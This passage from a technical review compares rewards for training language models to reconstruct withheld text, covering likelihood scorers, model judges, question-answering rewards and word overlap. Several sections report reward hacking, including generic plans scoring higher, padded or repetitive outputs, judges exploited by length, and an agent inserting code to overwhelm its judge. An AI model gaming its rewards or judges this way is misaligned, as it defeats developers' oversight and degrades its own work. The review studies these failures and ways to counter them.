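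Much of the improvement still came from the supervised term. When Tang and colleagues removed it from the 70-billion-parameter run, the likelihood of held-out proofs improved much more slowly and levelled off at a worse value.

JEPO's lead over SFT may not come entirely from better reasoning, either. Each time a proof is repeated in training, it follows different traces, and Tang and colleagues note that this adds variety. The variety could reduce overfitting and so raise the likelihood of new proofs, even if the traces contained no useful reasoning. One way to check would be to run SFT on the same proofs, each preceded by fresh traces from the untrained model.

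Tang and colleagues also scored proofs only by likelihood, because even leading models at the time had difficulty grading them. They did grade answers in an experiment with about 22,000 other mathematics problems. For at least 40% of these, a program couldn't reliably check the answer, which could be an entire inequality, for example. Whenever the program marked an answer wrong, a language model checked it again.

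On this combined score, JEPO ended slightly ahead of reinforcement learning with the program's verdict as the reward, especially on the problems the program couldn't check. Training on the program's verdict raised accuracy but did not make the reference answers more probable. A likelihood reward can therefore improve what a model writes, though the answers in this experiment were much shorter than a proof.

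### Rewarding a plan with a frozen scorer

Gurung and Lapata avoid the supervised term. They tested their method, verifiable rewards via completion likelihood improvement (VR-CLI), on 30 novels published in 2024 or later, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. They used 22 books (1,004 chapters) for training, four for validation and four for testing.

The policy reads about 6,400 tokens of material, including a sketch of the whole plot, the previous chapter and a synopsis of the next one. The frozen scorer, a copy of the original model, receives this material and the policy's plan, but not the reasoning before it, and calculates the perplexity of the real chapter. The improvement I is a percentage:

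I = 100 × (1 − perplexity with plan ÷ perplexity without plan)

If the plan lowers the perplexity from 20 to 19.7, I is 1.5. A set of thresholds turns the improvement into a reward:

| Improvement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

These small percentages are large changes in probability because the average chapter has about 2,500 tokens. Lowering its perplexity by 1% makes the whole chapter about 80 billion times as probable. Large gains were rare early in training, and the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's plans made the real chapters slightly less predictable on average, by 0.06%. The low first threshold lets the policy learn from small improvements. Because of the top threshold, improvements beyond 2% earn no extra reward.

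The frozen scorer removes the incentive that led models to leave their reasoning traces empty in the proof experiments. If the policy writes no plan, the perplexity doesn't change and the reward is 0. The scorer can't memorize chapters either, so any improvement has to come from the plan.

Keeping the plan separate from the reasoning also helps, because the policy can reason at length without putting that reasoning between the story and the chapter, where it might make the chapter harder to predict. But the frozen scorer never learns to use plans better. Groups in which no plan helps also provide no training signal, which may be why sampling more plans per chapter improved results.

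### What readers thought of the chapters

The original 7-billion-parameter model also wrote the chapters, so the trained policy could affect them only through its plans. Gurung and Lapata asked people who work in creative writing to compare pairs of chapters. Each pair of methods got 20 comparisons, five from each test book, with one reader per comparison.

| The trained policy's plans against | Preferred | Tied | Not preferred |
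|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| The untrained model's plans | 11 | 3 | 6 |
| SFT on the chapters, no plan | 18 | 0 | 2 |

Only the 11–6 result tests the reward, because both sets of chapters had plans. It is weak evidence, since a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if readers had no real preference. The win over SFT is decisive, but the SFT model overfitted the small training set and often repeated itself. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the trained plans barely beat having no plan, winning 53% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

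Gurung and Lapata also checked their assumption that more predictable chapters are better written. Across 60 comparisons, the improvement in perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.33 with readers' preferences. The link is probably real but weak, and readers often disagreed about which chapter was better.

The results by genre also show how loose it is. The last column compares chapters written from the trained policy's plans with chapters written without a plan, excluding ties.

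| Genre | Improvement before training | Improvement after training | Preferred to no plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 0.68% | 1.68% | 100% |
| Fantasy | 0.50% | 1.11% | 50% |
| Romance | 0.27% | 0.91% | 50% |
| Historical | −0.33% | 0.60% | 75% |

Training raised the improvement in every genre, and science fiction ranked first in both improvement and reader preference. Historical fiction had the smallest improvement after training but the second-highest preference. Readers made five comparisons per book, and some genres had only one book, so a difference between genres may be a difference between novels.

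### High rewards for generic plans

In one published example, the model's plan got worse while its score rose. The chapter comes from a novel about girls in a home for unwed mothers who cast a spell on their doctor. Before training, the plan described the spell, its ingredients and its effect on the doctor, and lowered the chapter's perplexity by 1.50%. After training, the plan mentioned the spell only briefly, moved on to events from the end of the novel, and repeated that the chapter "ends with a sense of closure", but it lowered the perplexity by 2.58%.

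After training, the reasoning also repeated more of the source material. The share of its three-word sequences that did not occur in the material the policy had read fell from 61% to 30%. The scorer has already read the same material, so copying adds no information, though it may draw attention to the relevant parts.

Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, found that plans trained with the original reward often turned into general writing advice. Such a plan can make almost any chapter of a novel easier to predict. They therefore subtract part of the improvement that the same plan brings to a random chapter from another book:

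contrastive reward = I(real chapter) − 0.5 × I(random chapter)

Suppose a generic plan improves prediction of both the real chapter and a random one by 1.6%, while a specific plan improves prediction of the real one by 1.5% and the random one by 0.1%. Ranking by improvement on the real chapter alone puts the generic plan first. The contrastive reward subtracts half of the improvement on the random chapter, so the generic plan scores 0.8 and the specific plan 1.45. The generic plan still keeps half of its reward, but a weight of 1 instead of 0.5 would reduce that to zero. All the plans in a group are compared against the same random chapter, so none gets an easier comparison.

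The contrastive reward made the plans much more varied, raising the ratio of distinct words to total words from 0.046 to 0.136. In an example from a mystery novel, the plan from the model trained with the original reward kept repeating that the chapter was important and that the reader was eager to know more. The plan from the model trained with the contrastive reward had a police officer tell a suspect who her accuser was, and described how the suspect would respond.

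Training raised the average contrastive reward from 0.07 to 0.67, while the policy's output shrank only from 832 tokens to 721, a much smaller drop than the collapse on proofs. The paper's main subject is a way to shorten the reasoning by replacing some sentences with vectors that the model feeds back into itself. This version wrote 193 tokens and kept 69% of the gain, so much of the wording in the longer traces seems unnecessary, although the vectors may carry some of the same reasoning.

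Readers again preferred chapters based on the trained policy's plans to those based on the untrained model's. But Gurung and colleagues did not ask readers to compare the contrastive reward with the original one, so it's unclear whether the more specific plans led to better chapters.

Comparing with another book also doesn't test whether a plan gets the events right. Naming the correct characters and setting makes the real chapter more likely but not the random one, even if the plan predicts the wrong outcome. For the news article, a trace that predicts approval and one that predicts rejection would both mention the committee and the merger, so comparing with an unrelated article would penalize neither. Gurung and colleagues suggest using other chapters of the same book instead, which would require the plan to fit the current events. But this might also make the policy less likely to mention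 true facts about characters who appear in both chapters.

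## How does a model judge decide that two passages mean the same?

A plan that wrongly predicts a committee will approve a merger can still make the withheld sentence about the committee more probable, because it names the right committee and merger. A semantic judge can catch the mistake because it compares the claims in the two texts. The developer gives the judge the attempt, the withheld text and written instructions, and a program turns the judge's verdict into a reward. The developer can change what the reward measures just by editing the instructions, but the judge may not follow them reliably.

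### What the judge reads and writes

Li and colleagues give their judge a predicted text and a reference paragraph. They instruct it to look for the same meaning rather than the same words, and to output a single line with a score of 0 or 1 and no explanation. Each verdict takes little compute because the judge reads a few hundred tokens and writes only a handful.

Their judge's input doesn't include the rest of the document. That could lower the score of attempt A ("Fearing higher prices, regulators blocked the deal"), which matches the withheld sentence only if the regulators are the committee. Adding the preceding paragraph would settle whether they are, but the judge would have more tokens to process.

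*UniDoc* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a graded score to train a model that answers questions about long documents. The judge is given the question and the two answers. It writes out the full sentence that each answer implies, compares the two sentences, and then gives a score from 0 to 1. Numbers must match exactly, although "9.5 million" and "9,500,000" count as the same. For text, 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical meaning, and the judge should give a 1 sparingly. An answer that doesn't highlight its key part in the required way loses 0.3, so the score reflects formatting as well as meaning.

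A yes/no judge can also produce a graded score. Before it writes a token, a language model gives every candidate token a raw score, z. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation*, compare the raw scores for "yes" and "no":

reward = exp(z_yes) ÷ (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If z_yes is higher by 2, the reward is 0.88, and if the two are equal, it is 0.5. The reward measures how confident the judge is that the passages mean the same, not how much of the content the attempt recovers. If the judge is certain that a half-right attempt is not equivalent, the reward will be close to 0.

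In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta grade the facts in a continuation on three levels. Their judge treats the human continuation as true and gives 1 for no false claims, 0.5 for possible false claims and 0 for definite ones, such as a direct contradiction. Plausible departures from the human text don't lower the score.

The table shows what a judge should return for the three attempts if it follows each set of instructions.

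| What the judge decides | A (right meaning, other words) | B (near-copy, reversed) | C (vague) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, yes or no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity of meaning, from 0 to 1 | close to 1 | unclear | partial |
| False claims, three levels | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The graded score for B is unclear because the bottom of the scale is "no overlap", and B overlaps with the original in almost everything except the outcome and the price effect. A judge could reasonably give it 0.5 and rank it above C. A developer who wants graded scores should specify how much a contradiction lowers the score. The check for false claims correctly rejects B but passes C, which contains no error. It might even pass an off-topic sentence, so passing the check doesn't show that the policy recovered anything.

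### Partial credit inside a group

With a yes/no verdict, a group that contains no correct attempt provides no training signal, and hard gaps will produce many such groups. Graded scores would provide a signal, but GRPO can turn a small score into a large advantage. Suppose a judge gives B 0.1, C 0.3, and two off-topic attempts 0. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation 0.12, so C's advantage is +1.63. That is almost as large as the +1.73 that A received as the only attempt to pass, so whenever no attempt in a group is right, the policy learns to write vague sentences.

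RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it keeps the proportions better. C would get 0.27 in this group, compared with 1 for A as the only attempt to pass.

### From strict equivalence to a valid opening

Li and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning on pre-training data (RLPT). For the next-sentence task, they instruct the policy to predict the "next most probable sentence". Training mixes this task with the middle-sentence one, in which the policy also sees what follows the gap, and maximizes

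expected reward on next sentences + λ × expected reward on middle sentences

where λ is between 0 and 1. Both tasks use the 0/1 verdict. The researchers also had a language model divide texts into reasoning steps instead of sentences, but saw no clear improvement.

The first, strict version of the reward compared an attempt with a single withheld sentence, but sentences carry very different amounts of information. In a mathematical solution, one sentence may contain a single formula while the next solves a whole subproblem. The policy couldn't predict where the author had ended the sentence, so its attempts often continued past that point.

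Suppose the article continues after the withheld sentence with "The companies plan to appeal", and the policy writes "The committee rejected the merger because it would raise prices, and the companies will appeal." Every claim is right, but the attempt says more than the withheld sentence, so a strict judge has to give it 0. Li and colleagues call such errors false positives, but a good attempt that a judge rejects is usually called a false negative. The attempt loses its reward, and if another attempt in the group happens to stop at the right place, GRPO also penalizes the one that ran on, so the policy learns about sentence length instead of content.

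Under the revised rule, the judge compares the attempt with the opening of a longer stretch of the document, so the attempt about the appeal passes. Li and colleagues report that the change made the training signal more stable, lengthened the responses and raised validation accuracy on mathematical problems, where the strict reward had produced only limited improvement. The finished method also raised scores on a range of benchmarks.

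Validation accuracy is the most informative of these measures. A looser rule passes more attempts even if the policy hasn't improved, so a higher training reward would be weak evidence of improvement. Response length includes the reasoning trace, so longer responses don't necessarily contain longer predictions.

The new rule favors short attempts, because an attempt that covers one clause earns as much as one that covers three sentences, and every further claim is another chance to be wrong. For example, "The committee rejected the merger" could earn the full reward without giving the reason. A developer could counter this by setting a minimum length, or by increasing the reward with the number of sentences the attempt gets right.

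### The author's sentence as the only right answer

Under either version, a sensible continuation that differs from the author's scores 0. For example, if the committee could just as plausibly have postponed its decision, a reconstruction in which it does so gets the same score as gibberish.

The argument for accepting this is that the target is objective. The author wrote one particular sentence, and whether an attempt means the same thing doesn't depend on taste. A polished style or an impressive tone should not raise the score. The rule also suits texts in which one step largely determines the next. In an example from Li and colleagues, the policy has to continue a calculation of a Fourier transform. The text already gives the results for the two parts of an integral, so the next sentence almost has to combine them, and the policy reaches that step by reasoning.

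In other texts, the reward favours guessing the most likely outcome. Suppose the article leaves a 50% chance of rejection, 30% of approval with conditions and 20% of postponement. A policy that always predicts rejection will be right 50% of the time, while one that predicts each outcome as often as it occurs will be right only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). Training therefore pushes the policy to give the same answer every time. A log-probability reward would be highest on average when the policy's probabilities matched the real ones. Surprising sentences are often the most informative, but attempts to predict them will rarely be rewarded, so the policy learns mainly from predictable ones.

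Graded scores give partial credit to a partly correct attempt, but a good continuation that shares nothing with the author's still scores low. To credit such a continuation, a developer can ask the judge whether the attempt is better than the reference instead of whether the two mean the same.

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a companion chatbot this way because an empathetic reply has no single correct form. The policy earns 1 if the judge prefers its reply to a reference reply and 0 otherwise. The references are replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro that scored 3 out of 5, so the policy has a realistic chance of beating them. The researchers also discard prompts on which the policy already wins reliably. When the reference is a passage from an existing document, its quality can't be set in this way. A weak policy might never beat a good journalist's sentence, and a strong one might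 always beat a careless forum post, so in either case the group would provide no training signal.

They also tested whether a reference helps a different scorer, a 72-billion-parameter reward model that returns a number instead of a written judgment. When the model scored replies without a reference, the policy began to exploit it after about 3,000 samples by writing longer and longer replies. When the model estimated the probability that a reply was better than a good reference, exploitation began after about 4,000. Turning that probability into a 0/1 reward delayed exploitation further but did not prevent it.

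Judging by preference also weakens the link to the withheld text. Attempt B reads as well as the original, so a judge that only picks the better sentence may not penalize it for reversing the outcome. Tan and colleagues accept this weaker link, arguing that a policy shouldn't reproduce a passage that is badly written, unsafe or false. In one of their experiments, a judge compared 16 continuations by the policy with each other and with the original passage, and training used the best and worst of them. The table shows how often the trained model's continuations beat the untrained model's on ordinary text.

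| Continuations in the comparison | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 16 attempts and the original, all compared with each other | 73.6% |
| 16 attempts, compared with each other | 71.1% |
| 16 attempts, each compared only with the original | 59.6% |

Leaving out the original passage made little difference, so most of the improvement came from the judge's preferences among the policy's own attempts. The setup in the last row, which is closest to the *Echo-N1* design, did much worse. One likely reason is that a single comparison sorts the attempts only into winners and losers, so it can't identify the best or worst attempt.

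A preference judge might also reintroduce the bias towards predictable text, since it is itself a language model. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested this on short stories, using judges at successive stages of training. When the judges were asked to pick the better story, further training raised their preference for the more predictable one by less than a percentage point. When they were asked instead for the more creative story, every trained judge failed a basic competence check that the untrained ones had passed, so a small change in the instructions can make a usable judge unusable.

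### How often judges are right

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) defines two error rates for a yes/no judge:

false-positive rate = share of wrong attempts that pass

false-negative rate = share of right attempts that fail

If the judge's chance of error depends only on whether an attempt is right, the average reward for a right attempt exceeds that for a wrong one by 1 minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. With rates of 5% and 10% respectively, the difference is 0.85. But if only 2% of attempts at a hard gap are right, then 1.8% of all attempts are right and pass, while 4.9% are wrong and pass, so nearly three-quarters of the rewarded attempts are wrong. Over many gaps, random errors mostly cancel out because they favor no particular type of wrong attempt, but errors with a pattern do not.

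*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how well judges agree with each other. Each judge checked answers to medical and science questions against a list of criteria, which resembles checking whether an attempt contains a particular claim. Its verdicts were compared with the majority vote of a panel of three leading models from different companies. These three models agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the panel, and the share of all the judge's verdicts that gave credit where the panel did not.

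| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Wrong credit, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrong credit, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The weak judges err mostly by being too lenient, which is more harmful than being too strict when most attempts are wrong. Size alone doesn't explain the differences between judges, since the 20-billion-parameter model did far better than the 30-billion one.

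Small judges can also be nearly useless without special training. Tan and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to tell real continuations from ones that another model had deliberately spoiled. Its accuracy was near chance at first, partly because it favoured text that seemed complete over text that fitted the context. Training it on pairs of real and spoiled continuations raised its accuracy above 90%.

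Judging is much easier with a reference. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* labelled 49 model-written critiques as right or wrong, then had judges either assess each critique directly or match its main points against a human critique.

| Judge | Price per million tokens | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $15.00 | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | $2.00 | 49% | 86% |
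| GPT-4o mini | $0.60 | 27% | 73% |

The sample is small, but the gains are large for every judge. GPT-5 mini with a human critique beat Gemini without one, at less than a seventh of the price. This favours asking a judge of reconstructions whether two texts make the same claims rather than which is better, because the first question is easier.

Judging one attempt in the style of Li and colleagues takes perhaps 400 tokens, which costs roughly 0.02 to 0.6 cents at the same prices. A training step with 512 gaps and eight attempts at each needs 4,096 verdicts, which cost about $1 with GPT-4o mini, $3 with GPT-5 mini and $25 with Gemini. A judge that reasons before its verdict could easily double these costs. Comparing every pair of attempts is also expensive, because eight attempts make 28 pairs and 16 make 120.

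Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that Gemini could judge empathy well only with instructions thousands of tokens long, so they trained their own judge. It picked the better reply 93.3% of the time on familiar data but 69.0% when the replies came from a different model. A trained judge can therefore be less accurate on new styles of writing, as the entailment model was in Frias's tests.

### Training against a judge

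Accuracy on a fixed test does not always predict which judge will work well as a reward during training. In the *Echo-N1* experiments, the reward model scored 98.0% on the familiar test set, better than the trained judge. Yet the policy soon exploited the reward model by writing maximum-length replies, while the judge's reward rose steadily.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues found a similar reversal with two judges that they trained to tell human replies from machine-written ones. The judge that was given only the reply recognized 91% of a collection of outputs that had fooled earlier judges, while the judge that was also given the conversation recognized 31%. But only the second judge was usable in training, because a policy trained with the first learned to sound natural while ignoring the logic of the conversation. This is another reason to show a judge the text around the gap.

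*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that simple patterns can defeat both general-purpose judges and specially trained ones, so an empty or trivial output may pass as correct. In experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to insert increasingly complex code that overwhelmed its judge. Adding a check on the output's style stopped this. Before a judge scores reconstructions, a program could reject attempts that are empty, contain code or address the judge.

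Other exploits resemble honest effort. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, training with a recall reward produced too many critiques, and training with F1 produced repeated ones. When Gemini matched all the points in the human critiques, recall was more accurate than F1 on the 49 labelled examples, at 94% against 86%. The researchers still chose F1 because training on recall raised the reward while benchmark scores fell. A reconstruction reward that counts how many of the withheld text's claims appear in the attempt would encourage the same padding.

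Su and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a model to write Thai headlines for Chinese news. Their judge had no Thai reference and compared each headline with the Chinese source, and longer headlines covered more of the source. They penalized headlines more than 2.5 times as long as the batch median, and added a second penalty for many repeated four-word sequences. The headlines still became wordy, perhaps partly because a penalty relative to the median can't prevent all the outputs from growing together. A final round of SFT on 10,000 headline pairs restored concise writing, and another model then preferred the new headlines to those of the initial SFT model 72.3% of the time. An equivalence judge should be less likely to reward length, because it can fail an attempt for making extra claims.

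Mahmoud and colleagues tracked exploitation over whole training runs. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel models rejected. With the weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving. A stronger judge thus narrows the gap between the training reward and independent evaluation but does not close it.

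The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, as "The committee rejected the merger" would if the criterion also required the reason. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer did not state. In most of the rest, the answer matched only the topic, and a judge making this error would accept attempt C.

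Even the strong judge could not correct for gaps in its instructions. Panel models rated the trained model's answers above the original model's when given the list of criteria, but below them without it. Training had made the answers more complete, which the criteria rewarded, but also less accurate and less concise.

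## Which reward follows content best when several are compared on the same task?

The fairest way to compare rewards is to train copies of one model on the same texts, change only the reward, and score every copy with the same measures. Few researchers have done this. In the test closest to text reconstruction, models trained with rewards based on answering questions recovered far more content than models rewarded for matching names or for BERTScore. In other comparisons, word overlap or embeddings ranked above a judge, partly because of how the tests work.

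### Asking questions about the attempt

A question-answering reward needs a reader and a checker. The reader is a model that is given the attempt and a question about the withheld text, but not the text itself. The checker compares the reader's answer with the correct one. Suppose the questions are "What did the committee decide?" and "Why?" Attempt A ("Fearing higher prices, regulators blocked the deal") lets the reader answer both correctly. Attempt B, the reversed near-copy, leads to two wrong answers. Attempt C mentions only "a decision about the merger", so it supports neither answer.

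The reward depends on which questions are asked. If the question were "What was the committee considering?", B and C would also get full marks, and the answer probably appears in the article before the gap. The same problem arises in *CapRL* (2025), which trains a model to describe images. A text-only model answers multiple-choice questions from the description, and the reward is its average accuracy. *CapRL* filters out questions that a model could answer from outside knowledge or from hints in the wording. With documents, a developer should also drop questions that can be answered from the visible context.

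The same idea works for notes and summaries. *AWM* (2026) trains an agent to take notes while reading long documents, and a second model tries to answer the question from the notes alone. A correct final answer earns a positive reward if the notes support it and 0 if they don't. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) rewards a summary of a student's past answers by how well another model can predict the student's answers from it. It also subtracts a penalty for length, since extra text can only help the other model find an answer.

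Good questions require a model that understands the material. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider this requirement unrealistic in their field, describing graphs of measurements over time. In *LineupRL*, they replace the questions with a lineup. A model reads the description and four series of numbers, then picks the series that the description fits. The test is repeated with the true series in each of the four positions, and the reward is proportional to the share of correct picks.

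The decoys have to be hard to tell from the true series without the description. When the researchers made decoys by shuffling or reversing the true series, the model found the true one 72.5% of the time without reading any description. They switched to real series with a similar average, spread, minimum and maximum. The resulting policy beat SFT and other reinforcement learning methods on every measure, though one measure was the same lineup task with different models choosing. A lineup for the committee sentence could include a version in which the committee approves the merger. Attempt B would then point to the wrong sentence, and C would fit every sentence in the lineup equally well.

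### Rebuilding a text from one activation

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, compared question-answering rewards with two alternatives. Their method, AVPO, trains a policy to reconstruct a text from an activation, a vector that a language model computes internally while reading. A frozen model reads a text of up to 64 tokens, and the policy receives only the activation at the last token. The texts include news, encyclopedia entries, scientific prose and users' requests to chatbots.

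The task avoids one difficulty of filling gaps in documents. The vector comes from the withheld text itself, so a plausible alternative is wrong, and a low score mostly reflects lost information.

A language model wrote two questions for each text, one about its gist and one about a detail. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, answers them from the attempt. The same model then grades each answer from 0 to 4 against the withheld text, without seeing the attempt. It is instructed to give 0 to an answer that is vague or gets a name, date or topic wrong. The researchers divide the grade by 4 to get the reward.

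The second reward is F1 over proper nouns and numbers, which falls when the attempt misses a name or adds a wrong one. The third is BERTScore.

Instead of GRPO, Zhao and colleagues use direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs. The policy writes eight attempts for each text, and the researchers pair the one with the highest reward with the one with the lowest. Training then minimizes

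loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(best) ÷ π₀(best)) − log(π(worst) ÷ π₀(worst))])

where π is the probability under the policy, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before the round, and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the policy favours the better attempt more strongly than the copy does.

The table shows the results after one round, in which Qwen3-4B both supplied the activations and wrote the attempts. Scores run from 0 to 1, though rescaled BERTScore can fall below 0.

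| Training | Gist | Detail | Names and numbers | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only (the starting point) | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 | 0.424 |
| Gist reward | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.201 | 0.348 |
| Detail reward | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.219 | 0.364 |
| Gist and detail equally | 0.341 | 0.417 | 0.211 | – |
| Name-and-number reward | 0.249 | 0.338 | 0.242 | – |
| BERTScore reward | 0.247 | 0.332 | – | 0.423 |
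| 35% gist, 35% detail, 30% names and numbers | 0.334 | 0.403 | 0.228 | – |

The gist reward did best on both gist and detail questions, beating even the detail reward on the latter. This is possibly because a detail question tests a single fact, which all eight attempts may get wrong, while a gist question draws on the whole text and can distinguish between more of the attempts.

The gist reward also made the policy worse at names and numbers, even though Zhao and colleagues kept a pair only if the better attempt scored at least as high on names and numbers as the worse one. They found that on encyclopedia texts, a trained policy still recovered about as many correct names and numbers but added more wrong ones. The question-answering reward doesn't penalize a wrong name unless it changes the reader's answer.

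Rewarding names and numbers directly raised that score by only 0.010 and left the content scores almost unchanged. The rewards often rank attempts differently. Among texts where both rewards produced a usable pair, the equal mix of gist and detail gave the same pair as the name-and-number reward only 14.2% of the time. The researchers chose the mixture in the last row, which keeps most of the content gain and nearly all of the accuracy on names.

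Training on BERTScore didn't raise BERTScore, so the run shows only that the policy learned almost nothing from these pairs, not that it exploited the measure. The selection rules also differed slightly, because the other rewards required a gap of more than 0.2 between the two attempts, while BERTScore pairs needed only a positive gap, although the researchers kept the pairs with the largest gaps. The gist run is stronger evidence against BERTScore. Its content improved while BERTScore fell from 0.424 to 0.348, so a developer monitoring the run with BERTScore would probably have stopped it.

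Random variation is unlikely to explain the main result. Zhao and colleagues repeated the mixed-reward run with five random seeds, and the gain in gist averaged 0.089 with a standard deviation of 0.010. The small gaps between the gist, detail and combined rewards are less certain.

### What the content scores leave out

Qwen3-32B supplied both the training rewards and the gist and detail scores in the table, so part of the gain could come from attempts that suit its scoring. Qwen3-32B ranks answers much as GPT-4.1 mini and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model do, with correlations of about 0.88. But agreement on a fixed set of answers doesn't rule out exploitation of the scoring model during training, as the experiments with *Echo-N1* showed.

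Zhao and colleagues also tested the method on harmful requests and on one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, neither of which appeared in training. Qwen3-32B still read the attempts and answered questions about them. GPT-4.1 mini graded the answers about intent and complaints, and fixed rules checked those about age and sex. The last column shows Qwen3-32B's score when it guessed without any text.

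| Question | SFT only | After four rounds of DPO | No text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the user asking for? | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| What is the patient's main complaint? | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| How old is the patient (within two years)? | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| What is the patient's sex? | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The improvement in gist also appears with a different judge. But after training, the policy no longer recovered some facts it had recovered before, and its reconstructions were no more useful for identifying the patient's sex than having no text. Few of the training questions were about age or sex, so leaving them out reduced the policy's reward only slightly.

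For example, a user asks about a herb that an unaccredited health practitioner says can cure everything. Before DPO, the policy wrote about a made-up supplement called "NeuroBoost" and scored 0 for intent. After DPO, it wrote a question about whether to trust "this new health product" and scored 0.75. The second attempt is closer to the original but vaguer.

Repetition grew with each round. These figures are for Qwen3-4B reconstructing texts from the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An attempt counts as repetitive if at least half of its four-token sequences are repeats.

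| Training | Gist | Detail | Repetitive attempts | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.346 | 0.433 | 1.5% | 29 |
| One round of DPO | 0.443 | 0.501 | 10.8% | 41 |
| Four rounds of DPO | 0.625 | 0.623 | 36.6% | 48 |

With a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model as the policy, 55.5% of attempts were repetitive after four rounds. The researchers never marked a repetitive attempt as preferred in a pair, but this didn't stop repetition from increasing. A reader can find the answer in a repetitive text about as easily as in a clean one, so the reward needs a separate penalty for repetition.

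It is also unclear how well these results carry over to GRPO. DPO uses only the best and worst of the eight attempts, so a reward has to identify those two correctly but can misrank the six in between, whereas GRPO uses all eight scores. The contrast within each pair matters, since SFT on just the preferred attempts from the mixed reward raised gist only from 0.254 to 0.257. Later rounds of DPO do resemble online training in that the policy writes new attempts before each round.

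### Word F1 beats a judge on short instructions

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) found that simple word overlap did best. Its method, FLIP, grades a response by having a small model guess which instruction produced it. The instruction is the withheld text, and the reward is the similarity between it and the guess. If a response names pandas as the animal that symbolizes the United States, the model may guess that the question was about China, which lowers the reward.

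The researchers tried nine similarity measures on RewardBench 2, a test in which a reward has to pick the best of four responses. Choosing at random gives 25%. These are the results for eight of the measures, averaged over four small models that guessed the instructions:

| Similarity measure | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Word F1 | 37.4% |
| BERTScore | 36.1% |
| ROUGE-L | 35.2% |
| BLEU | 34.9% |
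| Judge with 32 billion parameters | 31.8% |
| Cosine similarity of plain embeddings | 27.7% |
| Judge with 8 billion parameters | 27.3% |
| The small model judging its own guess | 21.0% |

Wang and colleagues give three reasons for word F1's success. A flawed response often leads to a related but different instruction, such as "Give an overview of the French Revolution, focusing on its causes" instead of "List three causes of the French Revolution". Word F1 penalizes the difference, while BERTScore may overlook it. Instructions are also short, which makes word overlap more stable and embeddings noisier. Finally, instructions often depend on exact names, and an encoder may place "New York City" close to "Los Angeles".

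The scoring rules probably contributed too, because a tie or a score in the wrong format counted as a wrong choice. Word F1 takes many different values, so it seldom ties, but a judge asked for a number from 0 to 1 tends to give round numbers. If the 32-billion-parameter judge had tied on 20% of the prompts, its accuracy on the others would have been 39.8%, higher than word F1's overall figure. The 21.0% in the last row is below chance, which suggests that ties or format errors lowered the judges' accuracy. In GRPO, two tied attempts get the same advantage, so ties matter less unless the whole group ties.

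The plain embeddings came from RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 encoder that learned by filling in hidden words. It wasn't trained to place similar sentences close together, so a modern sentence encoder might do much better. Word F1's lead over BERTScore is also small, and BERTScore is slightly ahead for one of the four models.

RewardBench 2 also measures whether a response is good, not whether two instructions mean the same thing. A judge could correctly decide that two instructions are equivalent and still lose a point because the response contained a factual error.

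Wang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using FLIP with word F1 as the reward. The policy's average on five benchmarks rose from 62.3 to 64.9, compared with 64.1 when FLIP's small model rated the responses directly. They didn't train with the other similarity measures, so we don't know whether word F1 would also have done best as a training reward.

### Three rewards for explaining exam answers

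In *Shaping Explanations* (Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues, 2025), embedding similarity came first, ROUGE-L second and a model judge last. The policy answers questions from the entrance exam for Italian medical schools and explains each answer. Each method scores the policy's explanation against a tutor's explanation, which the training data includes for every question.

Their embedding reward has an extra term:

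reward = 4 × [cos(attempt, tutor's explanation) − cos(attempt, average explanation)]

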